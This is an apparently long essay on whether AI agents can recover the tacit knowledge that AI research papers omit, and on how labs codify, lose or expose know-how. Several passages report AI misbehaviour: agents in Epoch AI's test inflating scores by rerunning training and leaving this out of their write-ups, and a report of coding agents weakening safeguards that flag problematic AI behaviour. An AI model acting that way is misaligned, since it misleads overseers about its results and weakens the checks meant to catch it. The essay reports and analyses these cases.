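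How much secrecy harms a lab's own work depends on what the lab hides. Restricting the exact mixture of training data to a few people does little harm, because others can do their jobs without the figures. Keeping engineers away from a troubled training run does more harm, because they learn to tell harmless fluctuations from faults by watching such runs. Tight limits also leave a lab with few people who understand each method. If only five people know why a setting has its value and three of them leave for Meta, the lab may have trouble explaining the setting to their replacements.

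## Can AI agents work out what a paper leaves out?

A follower that can't hire a leading lab's staff or steal its files still has the published papers, and AI agents may now help it fill the gaps in them. An agent can read a paper, write the missing program, run it, examine the results and try again. The British laboratories that failed to build a TEA laser from the literature had to find someone with a working one, whereas a company that fails to reproduce a training method can have an agent try fifty variations overnight.

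Agents have two advantages over a human newcomer. They can run more trials than a person would have the patience for, checking a recipe's choices one at a time wherever a small test takes little compute. The models behind them have also learned from most of the world's public code, which includes thousands of programmers' ways of handling a detail that a particular paper omits.

AI agents' programming ability is no longer much of an obstacle. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test built from real problems in open-source software. That is about as high as the test can measure, given its own errors. But SWE-Bench gives an agent the existing program and a description of what is wrong with it, whereas someone copying a method from a paper has to work out what the paper omits.

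### Giving the agent less and less

Researchers have made this kind of test harder by giving agents less of the original work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier tests, including CORE-Bench (2024). In CORE-Bench, agents had the code and data of published studies and only had to reproduce the results, so the main thing they had to supply was the setup.

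In 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers from the text, without the original code. OpenAI graded the attempts against detailed checklists it had written with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Models have improved a great deal since, so the agents' score is out of date, but the human score suggests that even skilled readers have to work out a lot for themselves.

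Other systems then tried to find the missing details elsewhere. AutoReproduce, for example, looks up text and code from the papers that the target paper cites. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PaperRepro, which goes further by treating the missing details as tacit knowledge and using a separate step to recover each kind.

### How PaperRepro fills the gaps

Li and colleagues begin with all the choices that somebody must get right to rebuild a paper's program. They then ask how much help an agent needs to settle each one, and define four levels of help:

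- R₀ is the paper alone.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds what happens when the agent runs its own version, including error messages, training logs and scores.
- R₃ adds a wide collection of related projects, with their code and results.

Let R ⊢ φ mean that the agent can settle choice φ with help R. A paper's tacit knowledge is the set of choices that the agent cannot settle from the paper (R₀ ⊬ φ) but can settle with everything else (R₃ ⊢ φ). Li and colleagues call a choice relational if the agent can first settle it at R₁, somatic if it needs R₂, and collective if it needs R₃.

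PaperRepro first chooses which cited projects to consult. Five language-model reviewers rank the candidates by how useful their code would be, and the system keeps the few with the best average rank after penalizing those the reviewers disagreed on.

PaperRepro then compares the target paper with each remaining project and sorts the parts of the program into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch. In one example from Li and colleagues, the target paper describes a system that recommends products partly by linking similar items in a network. One earlier project, FREEDOM, builds such a network once and keeps it fixed, while another, LATTICE, updates it during training. PaperRepro gave FREEDOM a relevance weight of 0.45 and a bonus of 0.15 because its code could be reused unchanged, for a total of 0.60. LATTICE scored 0.37, so PaperRepro chose FREEDOM's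 version. The paper's official program also keeps the network fixed.

Next, the agent runs the program, reads the errors and scores, and repairs it, repeating this until its results are close enough or it runs out of attempts.

The last step uses lessons from reproducing earlier papers. Before the test, PaperRepro sorted 191 papers into groups with similar methods and reproduced them three times. A language model looked for patterns that recurred across a group and kept those that also improved results on a separate set of 30 papers. In one field, the first round produced simple rules, such as keeping all the data on the same chip. The second produced training tricks, and the third produced advice on designing the method. For a new paper, PaperRepro looks up the lessons from the closest groups.

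### What a 10% gap means

Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers about recommendation, time series (data recorded over time) and graph learning (data about networks). They ran the agent's program and the official one, then divided the difference between the two scores by the larger score to get the performance gap. They counted a program that would not run as a gap of 100%.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for its strongest rival, AutoReproduce. All the systems used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap was below 10% on seven of the ten types of task, but about 25% on detecting anomalies in time series. Experts who read the code, three for each type of task, gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.23.

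The researchers then removed one step of PaperRepro at a time. In recommendation and time series, the full system's gaps averaged about 10%. They rose to about 50% when it could not run and repair its program. Without the lessons from earlier papers, they rose to 37% and 39%, slightly worse than AutoReproduce's averages of 33% and 36%. PaperRepro's lead therefore depended on its practice on 191 similar papers, which AutoReproduce did not have, as Li and colleagues describe it.

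An agent can also score within 10% of a paper's result while missing most of the paper's improvement over earlier methods. Suppose the best older method scores 70 and the new one scores 77. An agent that rebuilds the new method badly and scores 71 is only about 8% below the paper, but it has reproduced a seventh of the improvement. The experts' ratings give some protection against this, because the experts judged how faithfully the code followed the method.

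Two features of the test probably helped the agent. First, it could compare its results with the scores in the paper, so it knew whether something was still wrong, though an agent that keeps changing a program until the score matches may reach the right number with an incorrect method. Second, several of the test papers date from January 2025, many months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so the model may have seen some of them during training.

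### Would Collins call this tacit?

PaperRepro names its three classes after Collins's relational, somatic and collective knowledge, but only the relational class fits his category well. It covers details that authors leave out because they assume readers know them, as when Collins's cook doesn't mention in a recipe that the oven should be hot. An agent finds these details in the code of related projects.

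For Collins, somatic knowledge is held in the body. In PaperRepro, it is what the agent learns by running a program, such as that two tables of numbers have incompatible shapes. The agent gets this in words, from an error message. Deciding from a noisy training log whether a program is correct is more like a practised skill, but the agent could check its judgement against the published score.

Collins uses "collective knowledge" to mean knowledge that people gain only by living in a community. PaperRepro uses the term for a field's conventions, such as the standard way to prepare data, which the system collected as written rules. When Li and colleagues gave rules compiled by one model to other models, performance improved by 9.4% to 13.2% on average. They took this as confirmation that the knowledge was collective. By Collins's standard, the result suggests that the knowledge was relational,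 because one model could write it down and another could use it by reading. Practitioners could have written it down but had not.

The definition also excludes knowledge that is tacit in a strong sense, because it leaves out any choice that an agent cannot settle even with R₃. Some of the remaining 10% gap may consist of such choices, or it may all be ordinary mistakes. The definition also depends on the agent, so less of the same paper's knowledge would count as tacit for a better model that could settle more choices from the paper alone.

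A follower with a working program doesn't need to know whether the missing details count as tacit knowledge. In these crowded research fields, an agent could use public code and repeated trials to recover much of what papers omit. That weakens the barrier to copying where it was probably already weakest, since a human reader could have found many of the same details by spending a lot of time.

### Rediscovering a method, and copying it

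Epoch AI tested agents on a newer method and gave them far less help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, which is built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and no internet access.

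Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from repeated runs. When Owen and Bye excluded those runs and compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

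The later runs are more relevant to copying because they used newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of the method, though it did not mention SDPO in its account. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these models matched the original result, so knowing the method was not enough even on a small problem.

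That resembles the ByteDance team's first attempt to use DeepSeek's published algorithm, which fell well short of DeepSeek's own result. Fable 5.1 could not tell whether a few bad results meant that its version was broken or that it should keep going, which shows why Collins wanted papers to report how many failures to expect.

These results do not prove that the paper left out tacit knowledge, because the agents may have written poor code or wasted their computing time. The natural comparison would be a human team given the same paper and 3,000 GPU-hours. Also, PaperRepro could consult code from related projects, while Epoch AI's agents had no internet access.

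### More trials can mislead

One of the main reasons to expect agents to overcome the barrier is that they can run many trials, but Epoch AI's test showed how this can go wrong. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the method does nothing.

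Both models recognised in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way they had to check every result themselves. A follower without an expert to check the results might wrongly believe it had copied a method.

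Prime Intellect, a start-up that develops open AI models, found large differences between agents in this kind of judgement when it gave them a research task with quick feedback and no internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, but they differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Two followers with the same papers and chips could therefore get quite different results depending on which model they use.

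### Six days with an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents no known method to rebuild, so their experiment tests the ability to develop new methods more than the ability to copy existing ones. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, gave each to an agent and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model trained on tables has met data unlike its training data.

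The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault they met. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

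The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and closely resembled the original authors' early ideas. But the agents dropped them after testing them with small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model and, when those didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

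The agents had apparently learned from public text what researchers in a field try, but not how much evidence those researchers expect before abandoning an idea. Knowing how much evidence to expect is closer to Collins's strong kind of tacit knowledge than anything PaperRepro recovered. It resembles the baker's sense of how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable, and it is what the Glasgow physicists learned from their Moscow colleague.

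Criticism from AI reviewers did not help the agents much, and none of the 15 rounds of self-review ended in an acceptance. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Unlike Epoch AI's agents, they did not hide or misrepresent their results, perhaps because they did not have a single score to raise.

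Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They have released most of the material so that others can judge the papers.

Another project, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), let an agent choose its own questions. The agent produced five papers with written instructions but no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but low in novelty. Nobody had checked these ratings against those of human reviewers. The project concluded that such agents need the most work on choosing questions that matter.

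### Choosing between proposals

A lab also has to decide which experiments to run on its chips. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this skill in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. For each pair, a model has to say which proposal the researchers preferred.

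The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points on only 92 pairs, so Fable 5 scored less than two standard errors above chance.

Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% of 74 pairs right. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That kind of error might be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement, but 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

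They thought future models could close the gap with people. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general agent tests, scored near chance. Being good at carrying out tasks does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement.

The human researchers are an imperfect standard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they talked to one another. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised it to 68%, and keeping only the clear differences raised it to 77%. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, since some researchers had misread a proposal, or it may have made their opinions more alike. The models had no chance to discuss the proposals. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, because nobody has carried them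 all out.

This makes the skill hard to train. Reinforcement learning improves models quickly when a computer can check the result, as with the mathematics problems used to train the first reasoning models. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could also be used for this kind of training. They could not tell whether theirs was reliable, because it rejected everything and both papers deserved rejection.

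### Eleven minutes of a large run

Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours, which was generous for a test of this kind. Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours, so each agent's allowance would have run Meta's cluster for 11 minutes. That cluster had an unexpected failure about every three hours, so an 11-minute run would most likely have had no failures. The table compares the know-how these tests measure with what they leave out.

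| Know-how | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a published method | Li and colleagues; Owen and Bye, with the paper supplied | Methods with no public relatives |
| Telling a real gain from noise | Owen and Bye | Gains that shrink as models grow |
| Knowing when to drop an idea | Kirgis and colleagues | Ideas that need months or huge runs to test |
| Choosing between proposals | Baig and colleagues | Whether the chosen project succeeds |
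| Launching a full-scale run and keeping it alive | None | All of it |

Cost is the main reason for the last row. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* calls it prohibitively expensive to test whether a model can build its successor. Instead, it has agents try to speed up the training of a small image classifier on one GPU. An agent can learn from hundreds of attempts at this task, but a lab may get only one attempt at its largest training run.

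Researchers could test part of this skill more cheaply by showing an agent the log of an old training run, stopping at each suspicious moment to ask whether the run should continue, and comparing its answers with what happened. Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B and the logs of open projects such as OLMo would provide some material, though none from the largest recent runs.

In the closest known case to a real run, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller Luna model inside OpenAI from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training comes after the large pretraining run. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention Sol's part in this work, so outsiders cannot tell how much people had prepared for it. On 30 November 2026, AISI's *Technical primer*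 described agents at AI companies as running experiments and repairing research systems, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

An agent inside a leading lab can also have access to the lab's own code, training tasks and records of failed experiments, while the same model working for a follower has only what is public. More than 70% of the code in PaperRepro's first drafts was copied or adapted from related projects. For a secret method, most of those projects would be secret too.

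## Does automated engineering write know-how down or hide it?

An agent working inside a leading lab can use only what the lab gives it access to, which excludes what engineers keep in their heads or settle in unrecorded conversations. Labs that want agents to do more therefore have a strong reason to codify tacit knowledge, meaning to turn it into explicit forms such as manuals, code, tests or logs. But agents also take over the work through which engineers used to learn their craft, and they write code faster than anyone can read it. As a result, a lab could end up with much better records but staff who understand less of what the records describe.

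### A million lines that nobody typed

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a software product for internal use, with a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests and its documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository, where the project's files are stored, held about a million lines, which Codex had added in roughly 1,500 batches of changes called pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work had grown from three to seven, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

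Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, so this is a guess, and Lopopolo works for the company that sells Codex. The other figures are fairly consistent. The 1,500 pull requests over five months come to about 3.3 per calendar day for each of the three engineers, close to Lopopolo's figure of 3.5.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's underspecified environment. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had it write the missing piece, instead of telling it to try harder. In this way they built up a harness, meaning the documents, tests, tools and rules that surround agents and keep their work on course.

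Lopopolo writes that anything the agent cannot reach while it works, including chat threads and people's memories, "effectively doesn't exist". If the team settled a design question in a chat, somebody had to record the decision in the repository. Otherwise the agent would have no more information about it than someone hired three months later.

The team first tried putting everything into one long instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon filled up with rules that no longer applied. They replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines, which points to design documents, plans, logs of past decisions, and a report that grades each part of the product. Automatic checks confirm that these documents link to each other correctly, and a separate agent looks for any that no longer match the code.

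When documents were not enough, the engineers wrote programs to enforce the rules. For example, code in each part of the product may depend on other code in only one direction, and a program rejects violations with a message explaining how to fix them. In a talk also called *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo describes a check that requires every network call to include a time limit and a way to retry, so the engineer who knows most about reliability has to state that standard only once.

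Most of this was relational knowledge, like the hot oven that Collins's cook forgets to mention. An agent makes such gaps easier to find because it tries the recipe hundreds of times, and each failure points to something nobody wrote down.

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, is more cautious in *Harness Engineering*. Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and that the measures Lopopolo describes keep the code tidy without checking that the product does what it should. Böckeler thinks harnesses can make a developer's experience explicit only up to a point, and doubts that it will always be worth adding one to an older, messier program.

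### When writing things down pays

Engineers could have written much of this down years ago. The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that a lot of supposedly tacit knowledge is unwritten only because codifying it isn't worth the trouble. The first written version takes a lot of work, because somebody has to find the words and sometimes invent the vocabulary, but each further use takes almost none. Codifying is therefore worthwhile when people will use the knowledge often and it will stay true for long enough.

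They also warned that a group can know its manual so well that nobody mentions it any more. An outsider may then think the group's knowledge was never written down.

Agents help a team recover the time spent writing an automatic check sooner. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to turn a repeated complaint into a check that saves five minutes on every pull request. The team recovers those two hours after 24 pull requests. That takes 12 working days for a team that merges two a day, but less than three at the rate of OpenAI's team, which merged about ten a day. If an agent drafts the check and the engineer spends only 15 minutes on it, the team recovers that time after three pull requests.

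Large training runs are a harder case because they are rare and each one tends to use new hardware and a new design. A lesson that prevents one lost day on 100,000 GPUs saves 2.4 million GPU-hours, worth nearly $5 million at $2 an hour, which justifies the cost of recording it. The difficulty is knowing which lessons will still hold for the next run. A team can automatically check every change to an ordinary program, but it cannot launch a full-scale run to find out whether last year's rule about learning rates still applies.

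So on economic grounds, we should expect agents to push labs to codify everyday engineering first and the judgement behind the largest runs last, if at all. Lopopolo's product was an ordinary application, so it is weak evidence of whether that judgement could be written into a harness.

### Letting a model watch the expert

Cowan, David and Foray assumed that a person had to put the know-how into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried using a language model instead. They used 700 real conversations between maths tutors and young children, each ending with a mistake by the child. Expert tutors had written down how they would have replied. In an earlier project, researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they choose a reply and summarised the answers as three steps.

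Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. Then they recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave most of them one of several sets of guidance, and had each person reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o marked the replies out of ten.

Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on average, and those given the experts' own three steps scored 0.43 below. Novices given guidance that GPT-4o drew from the conversations matched the experts within the margin of error. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations helped no more than the three steps, so the extra benefit came from the experts' conversations.

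The model's finding was not very deep, though. Its guidance for tutors was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement, whereas the experts' version listed encouragement as one of ten options. Nearly all of the gain was in how caring the replies sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The experts could surely have given encouragement more prominence if asked, so this too was probably relational knowledge.

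The marking is a further weakness. In another part of the study, GPT-4o wrote replies following its own guidance, then gave them higher marks than the experts' replies. Its replies may have been better, or its marking may have been biased toward their style.

A lab has plenty of material for the same method. Its files show which changes reviewers rejected, which runs engineers stopped, and what they said to each other at the time. A model could read ten thousand of these decisions and draft the rules behind them, but it could not learn from decisions that left no trace, such as letting a training run continue despite a worrying trend.

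### A program without a theory

In his classic paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that records are not enough, because programmers mainly produce a theory in their own minds, and code and documents are secondary. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how best to fit a new demand into the existing design.

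Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but several of its proposals would have added clumsy patches instead of using abilities the design already had. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had changed the compiler without the original group's help, Naur could still make out the old structure, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. He thought that documents could not revive it and that a new team might do better to start again.

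On this view, probably no one ever held a theory of the OpenAI product's code. Reading a million lines at 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful reading, would take 2,500 hours, about all the working time three engineers have in five months. Lopopolo says that people may review the agent's changes but do not have to, and that agents now do almost all the reviewing. The engineers do have a theory of the harness. They know how the product divides into parts and what standard each part must meet.

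It is harder to say whether the agent has a theory of the rest. It starts each task afresh and learns the program by reading. If it can work out in a few minutes why a piece of code is the way it is, losing a team matters much less than it did in 1985. Naur's own remedy, starting again, also becomes practical when an agent can easily rewrite a program.

The early evidence is mixed. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and the code's structure drifted. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up. This looks like the decay Naur described, but in weeks instead of years. The team then wrote its main principles into the repository and had agents look for departures from them, and people can now review most of the repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo says nobody knows how well such a program will hold together over several years.

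Habits that suit this kind of project may also be wrong for others. When a test fails only some of the time, Lopopolo's team often just runs it again, because mistakes are easy to correct later and waiting slows the work. Rerunning a training run that occupies a whole cluster is expensive, and the GPT-4.5 team found its PyTorch bug by investigating intermittent failures instead of just retrying.

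Unread code can also hide problems more serious than untidiness. According to an October 2026 OpenAI incident report mentioned in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### What people learn when AI does the work

Harness engineers still need to recognise bad results, a skill they learned by writing code themselves. Several controlled studies have compared how much people learn when they work with and without AI.

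In a 2026 study at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers, most of them junior, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. They finished the task about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance. On a test afterwards without AI, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill most needed to supervise an AI. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it do the work, but they chose their own approach, so they may have been keener to learn. The experiment was short and used a chat assistant instead of an agent.

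Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar in a much larger trial, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who could use a plain chatbot solved 48% more in maths practice, but when they lost it they scored 17% below students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. Both studies suggest that understanding depends on how people use the tool, and a lab could choose the better way. But asking for explanations takes time, and labs want agents largely because they save time.

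People also seem to judge AI's effect on their own work badly. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they had known for years. With AI they took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The speed figure is out of date because models have improved so much since then. The misjudgement still matters, because it means that engineers' feeling that they understand their systems as well as ever is not good evidence that they do.

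Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Markus Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a program, some with AI and some without, and then asked new developers to extend the code without AI. The new developers did about equally well with both kinds of code, so AI assistance had apparently not made it harder to understand. However, the first developers were still steering the work closely, and the program was small enough for a person to learn.

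None of these studies followed engineers at a frontier lab over months, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) offers some clues. It reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

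OpenAI says this removes a bottleneck, and it does for a researcher with a broken experiment. But office hours also brought people who knew the infrastructure together with people who didn't, much as visits between laboratories spread the know-how for building the TEA laser. The experts learned from these meetings too, because they heard which faults were becoming common. The agent's answer reaches only the researcher who asked, though the exchange leaves a complete log, and office hours rarely left any record.

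### Judgement that ends up in weights

Some know-how may pass from people to machines without ever becoming readable text. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's judgement can be captured by written criteria in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, such as whether a project accepted a programmer's change, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many readers voted for a story.

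They then tried to predict these verdicts in three ways. The first used only programs that check something definite, such as whether the tests pass. The second added written criteria, such as whether a change does only one thing, and had a language model apply them to each text. The third trained a model on the texts and verdicts, with the criteria as extra help, and let it find whatever patterns it could.

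In predicting votes on short stories, the trained model ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 79.2% of the time, and the written criteria did so 66.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria captured 16.5 of the 29.2 points above guessing, or about 57% of what the model could predict. The rest was only in the trained model's weights.

The missing share was smaller in software, at 8% to 28% depending on the task. It was larger in academic research, where written criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. When the two methods disagreed about which of several papers readers would cite most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. Language models have also done worst at matching experienced people when choosing research, as the tests with pairs of safety proposals showed.

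Spangher and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. Adding criteria, rewording them and using a stronger model to apply them all stopped helping after a while. They also removed clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a text. They do not claim that the remaining gap is tacit knowledge. It could include audience habits that have little to do with good work, and citations and votes partly measure popularity. But the gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, as one would expect if it reflected Collins's collective knowledge.

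A frontier lab could train a model in the same way on its records of which code reviewers accepted, which experiments researchers continued and how they corrected the lab's agents. The model would absorb some of the staff's judgement and could go on using it after they left. But nobody could look that judgement up, and if asked to explain a decision, the model could give a sensible answer that left out the actual reasons.

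If engineering judgement is stored in a model's weights, even the model's makers would not know how that judgement works. This goes further than ordinary black-boxing, since the makers of a PCR machine know how it works.

Outsiders can see little of how far labs have gone in this direction, partly because the labs now treat the subject as sensitive. METR had access to internal evidence when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the removal as protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently, a leading lab now thinks its know-how for doing research with AI is worth hiding.

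### Where people still step in

If agents could already do a lab's work from start to finish, its staff's understanding would matter less. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how close they are. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure the agents' ability alone.

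Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. The distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge would suggest nearly the reverse, since the GPT-4.5 team compared watching a run to reading tea leaves, while serving code is text and a computer can test much of it.

One explanation is that monitoring is mostly routine. If a run is healthy for most of the night, an agent that reports no problem will usually be right, and the hard calls may be a small part of the total. Serving code, by contrast, has to be fast and correct on particular hardware and work with other internal systems, and one mistake can ruin it. But agents may also have learned much of the skill of reading a noisy chart, which would put that skill into model weights before anyone wrote it down. We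 can't tell which explanation is right from the average for all monitoring tasks.

Google DeepMind instead counted the code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) put these at about 88%, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. It also reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in AI's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true, since an assistant can be very useful while a person still takes part in most changes. The October figures are firmer evidence because Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of new products.

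The 12% of changes that Google's AI made alone and OpenAI's 46% of tasks measure different things, so comparing them does not show which company is ahead. At both companies, people still do a large part of the job. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

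People contribute partly by judging whether an answer is right. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to update old scientific programs. The agents could modernise and speed up the software, but they could not judge whether the science was right, and much of the work shifted to verifying the results.

Each time a person corrects the agent, the log records something the person knew and the agent did not. It also records the kind of failures Collins wanted scientists to report, along with the correction that worked. A few thousand such corrections might be the best description of a lab's tacit knowledge anyone has produced. The lab, or anyone who stole the logs, could turn the corrections into rules or train a model on them.

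### Easier to read and easier to steal

Know-how in an automated lab takes several forms, which differ in who can understand them and how useful they remain if stolen. The table gives rough judgements of both.

| Form | Who can understand it | How easily a rival could take it | What the rival would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the repository | Staff and agents | Very easily, as small files written for newcomers | A sense of which rules still matter |
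| Code and automatic checks | Agents, and staff for the parts they have read | Easily | The internal systems around the code, and often the reasons for it |
| Logs of agents' work | Agents, and staff one session at a time | Fairly easily in part, though the whole is bulky | The same tools and problems |
| Weights of internal models | Nobody directly, though anyone can run them | With difficulty, because the files are huge | The examples and staff needed to train the next model |
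| People | Colleagues who work beside them, in part | Only by hiring them, a few at a time | The team and systems they left behind |

Code is much smaller than model weights, so copying it out of a lab is much harder to notice. A million lines of code at 40 characters each take up about 40 megabytes, which a 100-megabit connection can send in about three seconds. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and the same connection would need about 22 hours to send it. A lab can watch for a transfer that long or limit how fast data leaves, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun doing so.

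However, the weights of a model that had learned from a lab's own engineers would be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary chatbot's, because they would also contain some of the engineers' judgement. The thief could use that judgement even if nobody understood it.

Codifying a skill can make it clearer to machines, less clear to staff and easier to steal. Suppose an engineer spends a night fixing an outage, then writes a check that every network call has a time limit. Agents always follow the check, so new engineers never see the mistake or learn what it leads to. In a few years, the check may be a rule that nobody can explain or dares to remove. The engineers who had to remake Fogbank were in much the same position, as were the weapons designers who came to trust their simulations after the veterans had left. A rival who copies the repository gets the check without going through the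 outage.

A harness is also unusually useful to a thief because it is written for a reader who knows nothing of the project's history. Unlike the plans Khan stole from Urenco, Lopopolo's repository includes a log of decisions, and the thief's own agents can read the whole repository and answer questions about it. The agents don't need a frontier model for this, because the best downloadable models are only months behind the leaders.

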